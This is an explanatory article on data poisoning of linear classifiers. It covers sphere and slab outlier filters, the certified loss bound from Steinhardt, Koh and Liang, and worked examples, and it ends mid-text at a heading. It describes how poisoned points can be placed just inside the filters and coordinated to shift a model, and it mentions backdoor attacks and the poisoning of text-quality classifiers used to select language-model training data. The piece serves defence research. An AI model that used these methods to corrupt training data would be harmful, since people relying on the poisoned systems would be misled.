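# Sphere and slab outlier removal and certified loss bounds for poisoned linear models

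## Poisoning a linear classifier: the setting and the threat

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds examples to the data that someone else will use to train a model, which changes what the model learns without modifying it directly. Systems trained on product reviews, reported spam or uploaded files are exposed because contributing an example often requires only a user account.

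An obvious defence is to delete the training points that lie unusually far from the others and train on the rest. The sphere filter deletes points far from the centre of their class, and the slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how to compute an approximate upper bound on the loss that any attacker can cause to a linear classifier protected by such filters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks whose poisoned points pass the filters and still badly damage the classifier on some datasets.

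Linear classifiers are small and old, but people still train them on outside data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, point to malware detection, recommendation systems and Amazon's SageMaker service. SageMaker offers linear models for tabular data and also trains them for images, using features from a pretrained network. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, justify using linear models by noting that they perform well on many tasks.

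A close relative also helps to choose the text on which language models train. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes a light text classifier, built with the fastText library, that scores web pages for quality. Its examples of good text come partly from top-voted answers on a Reddit forum, which is about as open a source as one could ask for. (fastText learns its word features along with the linear layer, which makes the training problem non-convex, so the 2017 bound does not carry over to it as it stands.)

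### Hinge loss and the support vector machine

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. Each input is a list of d numbers, x: pixel brightnesses, say, or word counts. The model is another list of d numbers, θ, holding one weight per feature. To classify x, multiply each feature by its weight and add up the products. This sum is the score ⟨θ, x⟩, and its sign is the prediction. (A constant offset is often added to the score; it changes nothing important here.)

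Training means choosing the θ with the lowest loss on the training points, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a point. The hinge loss of a point x with label y is

max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩).

For a point with label +1, a score of 2 gives a hinge loss of zero. A score of 0.4 gives a barely correct prediction and a loss of 0.6, while a score of −3 gives a loss of 4. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never lower than the error rate, and any upper bound on the average loss also bounds the error rate. The loss on a single point has no upper limit and grows as the point moves further onto the wrong side.

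A linear support vector machine, or SVM, is the θ that minimizes average hinge loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The penalty is a form of regularization that keeps the weights small, so that the model does not fit a few training points too closely, and λ sets its strength. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang get a similar effect in their analysis by capping the length of θ.

### What one bad point can do

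Suppose each input is a single number. The clean data are 50 points at x = 1 with label +1 and 50 points at x = −1 with label −1. If we leave out the penalty for now, θ = 1 gives every clean point a loss of zero.

Now an attacker adds one point at x = 200 with label −1. At θ = 1, this point alone has a loss of 201. The total loss is minimized at θ = −0.005, where the new point has zero loss and each clean point has a loss of 1.005, for a total of 100.5. The resulting model misclassifies all 100 clean points.

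While a point has positive loss, its gradient with respect to θ has magnitude |x|. The 100 clean points contribute 1 each, for a total of 100, and the poisoned point contributes 200 in the opposite direction. If the attacker had put it at x = 50, the clean points would have outweighed it and θ would have stayed at 1. A single point's influence grows with its distance from the origin, and an undefended learner doesn't limit that distance.

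Regularization does not protect the model in this example. With λ = 0.01, the answer is still −0.005. Koh and colleagues warn that stronger regularization can even make a model easier to poison. A weakly regularized model may fit the few poisoned points and still get the rest right, while a strongly regularized one has to fit one group less well to fit the other better.

Suppose the defender adds a filter that deletes every point more than 10 away from the true centre of its class. A point with label −1 can then sit no further out than x = 9, where it pulls with a force of 9, so the attacker needs 12 such points to overturn the model. The attack is still possible, but it now requires poisoned points equal to 12% of the clean data instead of a single point. The 2017 bound was designed to determine how much poisoned data an attacker needs on real datasets with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

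### The game between attacker and defender

Steinhardt and colleagues set out the contest as a game in four steps.

1. Nature supplies n clean points, drawn from the true distribution of the data.
2. The attacker studies them and adds εn points of their own. The number ε is the poison fraction: with 1,000 clean points and ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 30.
3. The defender receives the mixture, without any mark to tell the two kinds apart, runs the filter over it, and trains on the points that survive. The feasible set, F, is the set of all labelled points that the filter would let through and that are valid inputs.
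4. The resulting model faces fresh data from the true distribution. Its average loss there, the test loss, is the score. The attacker wants it high and the defender wants it low.

The attacker knows the clean data, the filter and the training procedure, and in the 2018 version also the test set. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption follows a principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret, since a determined attacker can often work the design out. Lacking the training data may not hinder an attacker much either. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) notes that such an attacker could use a substitute sample from the same distribution. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) reports that researchers still often assume the attacker has full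 knowledge of the model and its training. A dataset that withstands this attacker should also withstand a weaker one, but the assumption is pessimistic, because a dataset that fails against this attacker may still be safe enough in practice.

The attacker may only add points, not alter or remove them. This assumption fits systems that keep collecting reviews, user feedback or insurance claims, where submitting new data is easy but changing a stored record requires breaking into the system. It fits less well where outsiders supply the labels. Gupta and colleagues study an attacker who can only change the labels on existing points, and the 2017 bound was not designed for that attacker.

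### Three aims an attacker can have

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to raise the overall error on ordinary test data. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify any input that carries a particular mark, or trigger, and otherwise behave normally.

The sphere and slab results concern the first kind, and even a small upper bound on average test loss does not rule out backdoor or targeted attacks. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested two kinds of poison on a linear SVM that classifies handwritten digits. Mislabeling a random 20% of the training images lowered its accuracy from 84% to 79%. A backdoor at the same rate, with a small white square as the trigger, left accuracy at 83%, but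 the SVM then assigned more than 99% of test images with the square to the attacker's chosen class. Targeted attacks can require even fewer changes. In one set of handwritten digits, Gupta and colleagues found that changing just two training labels out of thousands could make a linear classifier label a particular 0 as a 4.

According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, ordinary performance monitoring usually catches indiscriminate attacks because accuracy drops so visibly, which arguably makes them less worrying than other attacks. But monitoring finds the damage only after training, perhaps after deployment, and it requires test data that the defender trusts. Suya and colleagues concede that targeted goals may be more realistic, but they study indiscriminate attacks because these interfere with the basic statistics of learning. That seems a fair reason, though for someone protecting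 a deployed system, a good result against indiscriminate attacks covers only one of the three threats.

### From spam filters to support vector machines

Some of the first poisoning attacks targeted spam filters. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns from a user's own mail. They sent it messages containing a whole dictionary of words. The victim's system correctly labeled these messages as spam, so the filter learned to treat every word in them as a little more suspicious, including the words in legitimate mail. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the most effective practical version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Like the distant point, the attack messages were few but extreme, in this case because they were very long. When they made up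 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the original mail together.

The same researchers proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a small filter with and without each message, compares the mistakes on a held-out sample, and discards the message if it causes too many extra mistakes. In a small first test, it caught every dictionary message and flagged no ordinary spam. It failed against messages designed to block one particular future email, because the harm did not show up in the mail already received.

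The phrase "data sanitization" comes from network security in the same period. *Casting out Demons*, a 2008 paper by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, is usually cited for it, though the group had already used the phrase in the title of an earlier workshop paper, *Data Sanitization*. They wanted to clean the traffic records used to train intrusion detectors. They cut the records into slices of a few hours, trained a small model on each slice, and had the models vote on which packets looked abnormal. The method relies on any given attack being confined to a few slices. The group acknowledged that an attacker who appeared in most slices would get the attack traffic voted normal, and they proposed that different sites share information.

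Biggio and colleagues applied poisoning to the SVM in 2012, using gradient ascent. Their method copies a real point, flips its label, and moves it a small step in the direction that most rapidly increases the loss on a validation set. It then updates the SVM and repeats. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single poisoned point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the error from flipping the label alone. With a linear SVM, they also ran into the problem from the last example. The loss keeps rising as the point moves outward, so they had to confine the point to a bounded region for the search to stop. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the point moved to a corner of that region and stayed there.

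Each of these defences had been tested against particular attacks, which is weak evidence that it will withstand a new attack designed by someone who has read the paper. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for a loss bound that covers every attack in the feasible set.

### The four test datasets

The 2017 bound and the 2018 attacks use the same four two-class problems. In MNIST-1-7, the task is to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Dogfish separates photographs of dogs from photographs of fish using 2,048 features computed by Inception-v3, a pretrained image network, so it is the closest of the four to current practice with linear layers. Enron is a collection of emails, 30% of them spam, and IMDB is a collection of film reviews to sort into favourable and unfavourable. Koh and colleagues report the errors below for an SVM trained only on clean data. The last column gives the number of points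 an attacker adds at ε = 3%, the highest value they allowed.

| Dataset | Clean training points | Dimensions | Clean test error | Valid inputs | Poison at ε = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Pixel values from 0 to 1 | 390 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | Any real numbers | 54 |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | about 5,100 | 2.9% | Whole-number word counts | 124 |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | Whole-number word counts | 750 |

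The 2017 paper gives Enron 5,166 dimensions and the 2018 paper gives it 5,116, but the difference is unimportant. The ratio of points to dimensions matters more. MNIST-1-7 has about seventeen points for every dimension, while IMDB has more than three dimensions for every point. Most of IMDB's dimensions are words that have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film.

The restriction to valid inputs is part of the defence, since a poisoned email cannot contain half a word or a negative number of words. The restriction is loose, because a list of word counts can be valid without matching any sentence that a person would write. A human reader would spot such a message at once, but the setting assumes more data than people can read.

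## Building the sphere and slab filters

Both filters start from the centroid of each class, the feature-by-feature average of its points. The defender then processes the data in five steps.

1. Compute the two centroids: μ₊ for the points labelled +1 and μ₋ for the points labelled −1.
2. Give every training point a score that measures how far it lies from the centroid of its own class.
3. Set a threshold for each class.
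4. Delete every point whose score exceeds the threshold for its class.
5. Train the classifier on the rest.

Each class gets its own threshold because one class is often more spread out than the other, and a shared threshold would remove points mostly from that class. Distances also depend on the units of the features. A price in cents produces distances a hundred times larger than the same price in dollars, so it makes sense to put the features on a common scale first.

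The filters differ only in the score. For a point x with label y, let μ_y be the centroid of its own class and μ_{−y} the centroid of the other. The sphere filter (Koh and colleagues call it the L2 defence) keeps the point if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y,

so r_y is simply a radius. The slab filter keeps the point if

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_{−y}⟩| ≤ s_y.

The angle brackets mean the same multiply-and-add operation as in the classifier's score. Here it gives the point's offset along the line between the centroids, multiplied by the distance between the centroids. The half-width of the slab is therefore the threshold s_y divided by that distance, ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖. A threshold of 6 gives a half-width of 1.5 if the centroids are 4 apart, but 12 if they are 0.5 apart.

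Steinhardt and colleagues first define both filters with the true centroids, a version called the oracle filter. A real defender doesn't know the true centroids and usually has to estimate them from training data that includes the poison, so the attacker can shift the estimates. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the defender has a separate clean sample from which to compute the centroids.

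### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the centroids are (2, 0) for the positive class and (−2, 0) for the negative class, so they are 4 apart. Let the radius be 3 and the slab threshold 6, which gives a half-width of 6/4 = 1.5. Here are four points that all have the label +1.

| Point | Distance from (2, 0) | Slab score | Offset along the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2.9) | 2.90 | 0 | 0 | Passes both |
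| (0.6, 2.6) | 2.95 | 5.6 | 1.4 | Passes both |
| (−0.5, 0) | 2.50 | 10 | 2.5 | Fails the slab |
| (2, 4) | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | Fails the sphere |

The sphere filter alone leaves a disc around (2, 0). The slab filter alone leaves an infinite vertical strip from 0.5 to 3.5 on the horizontal axis. A positive point at (2, 1,000,000) would pass it, so the slab filter is not much use without some other limit on distance. Together, the filters leave a disc with its left and right ends sliced off, 3 wide and 6 tall. In three dimensions, the region is a ball with two opposite caps sliced off, and the same holds in higher dimensions.

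Whether a point passes the filters depends on its label as well as its position. With the label −1, the point (−0.5, 0) would only just pass both filters, because it lies exactly 1.5 from the negative centroid.

In this example, every positive point that passes the slab filter has a horizontal coordinate of at least 0.5, and every negative point that passes has one of at most −0.5. Training a linear classifier on such a point can only push the first weight up, so no amount of feasible poison can reverse that weight. With the sphere filter alone, the attacker could place a positive point at (−1, 0) and push the weight down. The attacker can still move the second weight, since a positive point at (0.6, 2.6) pushes it much harder than it pushes the first.

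Wang and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to check the threshold. They study logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smoother loss than the hinge loss, in a setting where the model updates after each new example. If the feasible set for either class contains the origin and all points close to it, the attacker can find a feasible point in every direction and quickly steer the model to any target. In the example, the origin is inside the disc, at distance 2 from the centroid, but outside the slab.

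### Choosing the thresholds

The usual way to set a threshold is to choose what share of the points to delete. Steinhardt and colleagues give 30% as an example, and their illustrations put the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data. Koh and colleagues delete 5% of each class in their 2018 tests. If the sphere and slab filters would each delete 30% on their own, together they delete between 30% and 60%, depending on how many of the same points they pick.

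A tight threshold removes clean points, and the ones it removes aren't a random sample. The slab filter deletes the points that lie furthest towards the other class, which are often the ones that determine an SVM's boundary. A tight threshold also weakens the 2017 bound, which assumes that the defender trains on all the clean points, including those the filter removes. Steinhardt and colleagues expect this to make little difference as long as the filter doesn't remove important clean points.

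Wang and colleagues measured the trade-off on four datasets. Attackers supplied 10% of a stream of examples, and the filters kept 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the clean ones. The model usually made the fewest errors when the filter kept 70% or 90%. Stricter filters slowed learning by discarding too many clean examples, while looser ones let the poison degrade the model quickly. These streams contained at most 1,000 examples, so losing a clean example probably hurt the model more than it would with a training set of 25,000. I would not read the result as a case for keeping 70% rather than 95% of the clean examples in a large dataset.

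A percentile computed on the training data is also vulnerable because the poisoned points count towards it. Suppose there are two classes of 1,000 clean points each, ε = 3%, and the attacker labels all 60 poisoned points +1. That class now has 1,060 points, and a 5% rule deletes the 53 with the highest scores. If all 60 poisoned points lie far outside the clean ones, seven survive, however far away the attacker placed them. The defender therefore has to delete a larger share of each class than the poison could make up, or take the thresholds from trusted data.

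### Valid inputs

The limits on valid inputs shrink the feasible set further. When the features are word counts, most coordinates of a centroid are close to zero because most words are rare, so a message's distance from the centroid is roughly the square root of the sum of its squared counts. A message with 100 different words, once each, is about 10 from the centroid, as is a message that repeats one rare word ten times. A message that lists 10,000 different words is about 100 away. A sphere filter would easily catch the dictionary messages that worked against SpamBayes, but an attacker who keeps to an ordinary length can still choose the words freely.

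Defenders can add stricter rules of this kind. Steinhardt and colleagues mention one from earlier work on text, which accepts only documents made up of words from an approved list. The attacker cannot shift this rule by adding data. Whole-number limits, however, make it much harder for the analyst to search the feasible set for the most damaging point. Steinhardt and colleagues drop these limits when they compute their upper bounds for text, which enlarges the set, so the upper bounds remain valid.

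### Why distance filters weaken in high dimension

A radius of 3 meaningfully restricted the attacker in two dimensions, but with thousands of features, a radius large enough to keep the clean data leaves far more room for poisoned points.

Suppose a class has d features that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. A clean point's squared distance from the centroid is the sum of d squared deviations, each averaging 1, so the squared distance is about d and the distance is about √d. With 10,000 features, a typical clean point is about 100 away from its centroid, but only about 1 away in any single feature.

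The distances also barely vary. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) shows that for Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, the squared distance rarely differs from d by more than a few multiples of √d. At 10,000 dimensions, more than 99% of clean points lie between 98 and 102 from the centroid, so a radius of 98 would delete almost the whole class.

In high dimensions, a strict threshold therefore deletes many more points while barely restricting the attacker. In two dimensions, going from deleting 5% of the points to deleting 30% shrinks the radius from 2.45 to 1.55, a cut of more than a third. In 10,000 dimensions, the same change shrinks it from about 101.2 to 100.4, so the defender loses another quarter of the class to reduce the attacker's available distance by less than 1%.

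Now suppose the attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the class, all of it at distance 100 from the centroid in the same direction. The poison is 0.03/1.03, or 2.9%, of the mixture, so it moves the mean by about 2.9, or 2.9 standard deviations of a single feature. None of the poisoned points lies further out than a typical clean point. With 10,000 clean points, there are 300 poisoned points, and placing them in random directions would move the mean by only about 0.17, because their effects would mostly cancel. The larger shift comes from coordination between the points, which a filter that scores points one at a time cannot detect. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call such a group a "conspiracy" of outliers.

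The sphere filter can miss even crude poison, such as a typical negative point that the attacker relabels as positive. If the centroids are 4 apart, the relabeled point lies about 100.08 from the positive centroid and a genuine positive point lies about 100 from it, so the filter cannot separate them.

### What the slab covers and what it leaves open

The slab filter does much better with the relabelled point because it measures distance along a single line. Clean points have a standard deviation of 1 along that line, however many other features there are. A slab that keeps 95% of them has a half-width of 1.96 and deletes about 98% of the relabelled points, which lie around 4 away. A stricter threshold also helps here, since keeping 70% narrows the half-width to 1.04.

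But the slab restricts only one direction out of 10,000. If the sphere has a radius of 100, a point at the edge of the slab can still be 99.98 away from the line, in any direction perpendicular to it.

Whether a shift in the mean harms the classifier depends on the directions the classifier uses. If the poison lies 100 away along an uninformative feature, a weight of 0.02 on that feature changes the poison's scores by 2 and a typical clean score by about 0.02, so the model can fit the poison with little other change.

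The danger is greater when the classifier relies on directions outside the line between the centroids, as it often does when features are correlated or differ in spread. Suppose θ leans away from that line by 10 degrees, with a radius of 100 and a slab half-width of 1.5. The furthest that a poisoned point can go against θ is then

1.5 × cos 10° + 99.99 × sin 10° ≈ 18.8.

The limit would be 1.5 with perfect alignment and 100 with no slab. An imperfectly aligned slab therefore still lowers the limit a good deal, but a small angle of misalignment undoes much of the reduction.

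### The same error in robust statistics

Statisticians faced the same obstacle in a simpler problem, estimating the mean of data when a share ε of the points may be corrupt. In one dimension the median works well, with an error of about ε. In many dimensions, one can take the median of each feature separately, but each feature is then off by about ε, and over d features the errors can add up to a distance of ε√d. For 3% corruption and 10,000 features, this distance is about 3.

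Diakonikolas and Kane show that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can do just as badly when the outliers all lie in one direction. The University of Washington lecture gives the same rate for a truncated mean, which discards the points outside a ball and averages the rest. Even an oracle sphere filter, which centres the ball on the true mean, would not remove this error. Bahng and Zhang (2026), in *Lecture 15*, also describe the attack as placing poison just inside the ball, shifted in a single direction.

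None of this is a fundamental limit. For Gaussian data, the best achievable error is of order ε regardless of the number of features, and since 2016 researchers have had efficient algorithms that come close to it by looking for directions in which the data vary too much. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), one of the original papers, the algorithm still begins by deleting distant points, a step called "naive pruning". This step, which is essentially all a sphere filter does, only limits how far out the remaining outliers can be, and the rest of the algorithm deals with them.

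However, the number of features can exaggerate the problem, because the typical distance of a clean point depends on the total variance over all features. Anderson and Phillips (2025) note in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* that data with bounded total variance can behave well even when there are more dimensions than points. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) accordingly uses the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the most variable direction.

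Suppose 100 features have a variance of 1 and the other 9,900 have a variance of 0.01. The total variance is 199, so the effective rank is 199 and a typical clean point lies about 14 from its centroid, not 100. Poison at that distance, again at 3%, moves the mean by about 0.4. But the sphere filter allows the same distance in every direction, so the poison can cause this shift along a low-variance feature. The standard deviation there is 0.1, so a shift of 0.4 is still four standard deviations.

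*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) dismisses both filters as not viable because they fail on IMDB, but failure on one high-dimensional dataset is weak grounds for rejecting them everywhere. IMDB is close to the worst case because, according to Steinhardt and colleagues, its many irrelevant features enlarge the feasible set without a matching increase in the separation between the classes.

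## Computing the certified bound when the filter is fixed

A filter is fixed if nothing the attacker adds can change which points pass it. The oracle sphere and slab filters are fixed, and so is a filter whose centroids and thresholds come from a separate trusted sample. With a fixed filter, the defender knows the feasible set F before the attack begins and wants to find how high the test loss could go if the attacker adds εn points from F.

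The worst-case test loss is hard to compute directly. The poison affects the test loss only through the trained model, so a search over attacks has to retrain the model for every attack it tries. This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimization is nested inside another, and Steinhardt and colleagues note that such problems are intractable in general. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tackles the bilevel problem directly for a different loss, but leaves optimality gaps for future work to reduce. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues instead replaced the test loss with something easier to maximize.

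### From test loss to the minimax loss

Let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the hinge loss of the model θ on the point (x, y), and let θ̂ be the defender's trained model. Let C(θ) and P(θ) be the total losses on the clean and poisoned points, each divided by n. There are εn poisoned points, so P(θ) is ε times their average loss. The derivation makes three replacements.

1. Replace the test loss of θ̂ with C(θ̂), its average loss on the clean training points. These points come from the same distribution as the test data, so the two losses should be close unless the model has overfitted.
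2. Replace C(θ̂) with C(θ̂) + P(θ̂). Hinge loss is never negative, so this can only make the number larger.
3. Assume that the defender keeps every clean point. The attacker gains nothing from points outside F, which the filter would delete, so the defender trains on all the clean points and all the poison.

Adding the poison's own loss may look like a strange thing to do, since nobody cares how well the model fits the poison. But C + P is exactly what the defender minimizes during training. The attacker now tries to raise the same number that the defender tries to lower, which makes the contest a zero-sum game and much easier to analyse. After training, the value of C + P is the lowest that any θ can achieve, and the attacker's best result is the minimax loss:

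M = max over poison in F of { min over θ of [C(θ) + P(θ)] }.

Here θ ranges over all weight vectors of length at most ρ, a limit that replaces the usual regularization penalty on θ. Koh and colleagues restate the derivation with the penalty instead, and the steps are the same.

Only the second replacement is a proved inequality. The other two are approximations, so the 2017 paper calls its upper bounds on test loss approximate.

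### Making the defender move first

M still contains a nested problem, because the defender picks θ after seeing the poison. If the defender had to commit to θ first, the attacker could choose the poison to suit it. Moving second cannot hurt the attacker, so the loss in this version of the game is at least M.

The new order also makes the attacker's problem simple. Once θ is fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss and has no effect on the others, so the attacker can do no better than to find the single worst point in F and repeat it εn times. This gives

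U(θ) = C(θ) + ε × max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y),

and M ≤ U(θ) for every θ.

Because the bound holds for every θ, an analyst can plug in any model and get a number U(θ) that M cannot exceed. The certified bound U* is the lowest U(θ) that the analyst finds. Poor optimization over θ can make U* too high to be useful, but never too low. By contrast, when an analyst tests a filter by searching for attacks, a poor search makes the filter look safer than it is.

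### Finding the worst feasible point

Computing C(θ) is easy, so the work lies in finding the feasible point with the highest loss. The hinge loss rises as y⟨θ, x⟩ falls, so this means making y⟨θ, x⟩ as small as possible. For each label y, the problem is

minimize y⟨θ, x⟩ subject to ‖x − μ_y‖² ≤ r_y² and |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_{−y}⟩| ≤ s_y.

This is a quadratic program with a linear objective, a quadratic constraint from the sphere, and linear constraints from the slab. The analyst solves it once for each label and keeps the point with the higher loss.

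With the sphere filter alone, no solver is necessary. Start at the centroid, walk in the direction that lowers y⟨θ, x⟩ fastest, and stop at the edge of the ball:

x = μ_y − y r_y θ/‖θ‖, with loss max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + r_y‖θ‖).

The last term contributes ε r_y‖θ‖ to U(θ), so the attacker's freedom to place points adds a penalty on long weight vectors, scaled by the poison fraction times the radius. If the defender doubles the radius, this penalty grows as much as if the attacker doubled the amount of poison.

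If the sphere's worst point lies inside the slab, it is also the worst point for the two filters combined. Otherwise, the worst point lies on the face of the slab. Its distance from the class centroid is the half-width h along the line between the centroids and √(r_y² − h²) at right angles to that line. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the centroids were at (±2, 0), the radius was 3 and the half-width was 1.5. For θ = (0.8, 0.6), the worst positive point the sphere allows is (−0.4, −1.8), with a loss of 2.4. The slab excludes that point, and the worst remaining point is about (0.5, −2.6), with a loss of 2.16. The slab helps so little here because θ is 37 degrees away from the line between the centroids.

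A solver is needed when F includes further limits, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. Steinhardt and colleagues ignored those limits for their image data. The bound remains valid without them, just as it does when the whole-number limits are dropped for text. Their method needs only an efficient way to find the worst point. For logistic regression, or any other loss that depends on the point only through y⟨θ, x⟩, the search is the same as for the hinge loss.

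### A worked bound in one dimension

Suppose each input is a single number, with half of the clean points at x = 2 with label +1 and the other half at x = −2 with label −1. The centroids are then 2 and −2. Let ε = 0.03, use only the sphere filter, and give both classes the radius r. For a positive θ, the clean loss is max(0, 1 − 2θ). The worst positive point is at x = 2 − r, and the worst negative point is its mirror image, with the same loss. The formula becomes

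U(θ) = max(0, 1 − 2θ) + 0.03 × max(0, 1 − (2 − r)θ).

With a radius of 1, the worst feasible positive point is at x = 1, which is still on the correct side. At θ = 1, this point and the clean points all have zero loss, so the bound is 0 and no feasible poison can raise the loss above that.

With a radius of 3, the worst positive point is at x = −1, where its loss is 1 + θ. Raising θ towards 0.5 lowers the clean loss by 2 per unit of θ and raises the poison term by 0.03 per unit. Beyond 0.5, the clean loss stays at zero while the poison term keeps rising. The minimum is therefore at θ = 0.5, and the bound is 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.045.

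But wherever the attacker places 3% poison within this radius, the trained θ is at least 0.5 and every clean point has zero loss. The 0.045 comes entirely from loss on the poisoned points, which the calculation included by adding P(θ̂). The next table shows the same calculation for larger radii and the highest loss that any feasible attack could cause on the clean points.

| Radius | θ that minimizes U | Certified bound | Highest possible clean loss |
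|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.03 | about 1.03 |

For radii from 2 to about 68.7, the bound is 0.015r and the true damage stays at zero. At about 68.7, the poison's pull on θ, 0.03 × (r − 2), reaches 2 and matches the pull of the clean points. The minimizer then drops from 0.5 to 0, and the model goes from undamaged to misclassifying every clean point. The bound is 1.03 at this radius and stays there for every larger radius.

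The bound is therefore exact at both ends of the table and much too high in between. At a radius of 60 the data are perfectly safe, but someone who computed the bound of 0.90 would reasonably conclude that the filter was useless. A low bound is good evidence of safety, but a high one may reflect either a real weakness or poison that the model does not fit. Koh and colleagues describe the same effect in real attacks with little poison. If no model fits both groups of points well, training fits the clean points and leaves a high loss on the few poisoned ones. When the model does fit the poison well, P(θ̂) is close to zero and the replacement loosens the bound very little.

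At a radius of 2, the feasible set reaches the origin. A point at x = 0 has a score of zero and a loss of 1 under every θ, so the bound is at least ε whenever the origin is feasible. This holds in any number of dimensions, as long as the score has no constant offset.

### The algorithm

To minimize U(θ) when there are thousands of features, Steinhardt and colleagues start from θ = 0 and repeat the following steps εn times, once for each poisoned point the attacker may add.

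1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current θ.
2. Compute U(θ), and store it as U* if it is the lowest value so far.
3. Add the point to a list, the candidate attack.
4. Move θ a small step in the direction that most quickly reduces the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the new point.

The fourth step uses a variant of regularized dual averaging. It keeps a running sum z of all the steps so far and sets θ = z/λ. The divisor λ (not the SVM's penalty strength) starts at 1/η, where η is the step size, and grows whenever the length of θ would otherwise exceed the cap ρ.

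This run of the example with radius 3 uses 2,000 clean points, and therefore 60 rounds, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 1. In every round, the point x = −1 with label +1 is a worst feasible point.

| Round | θ | Clean loss | 0.03 × worst feasible loss | U(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 1.030 |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.606 | 0.036 | 0.642 |
| 3 | 0.394 | 0.212 | 0.042 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0.591 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
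| 34 | 0.501 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The clean points raise θ in large steps until they all have zero loss. The poison then lowers θ by 0.003 per round. In round 35, θ falls just below 0.5, the clean points raise it to 0.695, and the slow decrease restarts. U(θ) rises when θ jumps, so the algorithm stores the lowest value of U(θ) rather than the last.

U(θ) is valid at any θ, so an analyst who only needs the bound does not have to stop after εn rounds. An attack needs εn poisoned points, and running εn rounds produces a list of that length. The version that Koh and colleagues describe begins with some extra rounds in which it records no points.

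### Regret and Proposition 1

The candidate attack gives a lower bound on M, which limits how far the upper bound U* can be above M. Let A be the value of C + P after the defender trains on the clean data and the candidate attack. M is the highest such value over all feasible attacks, and the candidate is one of them, so A ≤ M ≤ U*. If A and U* are close, both are close to M.

Proposition 1 in the 2017 paper limits the distance between them in terms of regret, a concept from online learning. In that field, a learner picks a θ in each round and only then sees the loss function for the round. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single θ chosen in hindsight:

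Regret(T) = Σ f_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ f_t(θ).

In this setting, θ_t is the model in round t, and f_t(θ) is C(θ) plus ε times the loss of θ on the poisoned point found in that round. The proposition then states that, for a convex loss,

U* − A ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn).

The proof takes three short steps.

- The point in round t is the worst feasible one for θ_t, so f_t(θ_t) is exactly U(θ_t). The learner's average loss is therefore an average of upper bounds, and it cannot be lower than U*, the smallest of them.
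- Averaging the functions f_t over all εn rounds gives C(θ) plus 1/n times the total loss of θ on the listed points, which is the training loss on the clean data and the candidate attack. The best θ in hindsight is thus the model that the defender would learn, and its average loss is A.
- Average regret is the learner's average loss minus that of the best θ in hindsight, so it is at least U* − A.

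Any learning method whose average regret shrinks to zero will therefore bring the two numbers together. Steinhardt and colleagues show that, with the right step size, the average regret of their own update falls at least as fast as 1/√T, so running four times as many rounds halves the guaranteed maximum gap. When the length cap keeps forcing λ upward, average regret falls faster, as log(T)/T.

In the run above, the average regret over 60 rounds is about 0.033, almost as large as the bound, but the actual gap between U* (0.04503) and A (0.045) is tiny. The analyst can always measure the gap directly by training one more model on the candidate attack, so the regret guarantee is mainly useful for explaining why the gap tends to be small.

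### Why the attack needs the whole list

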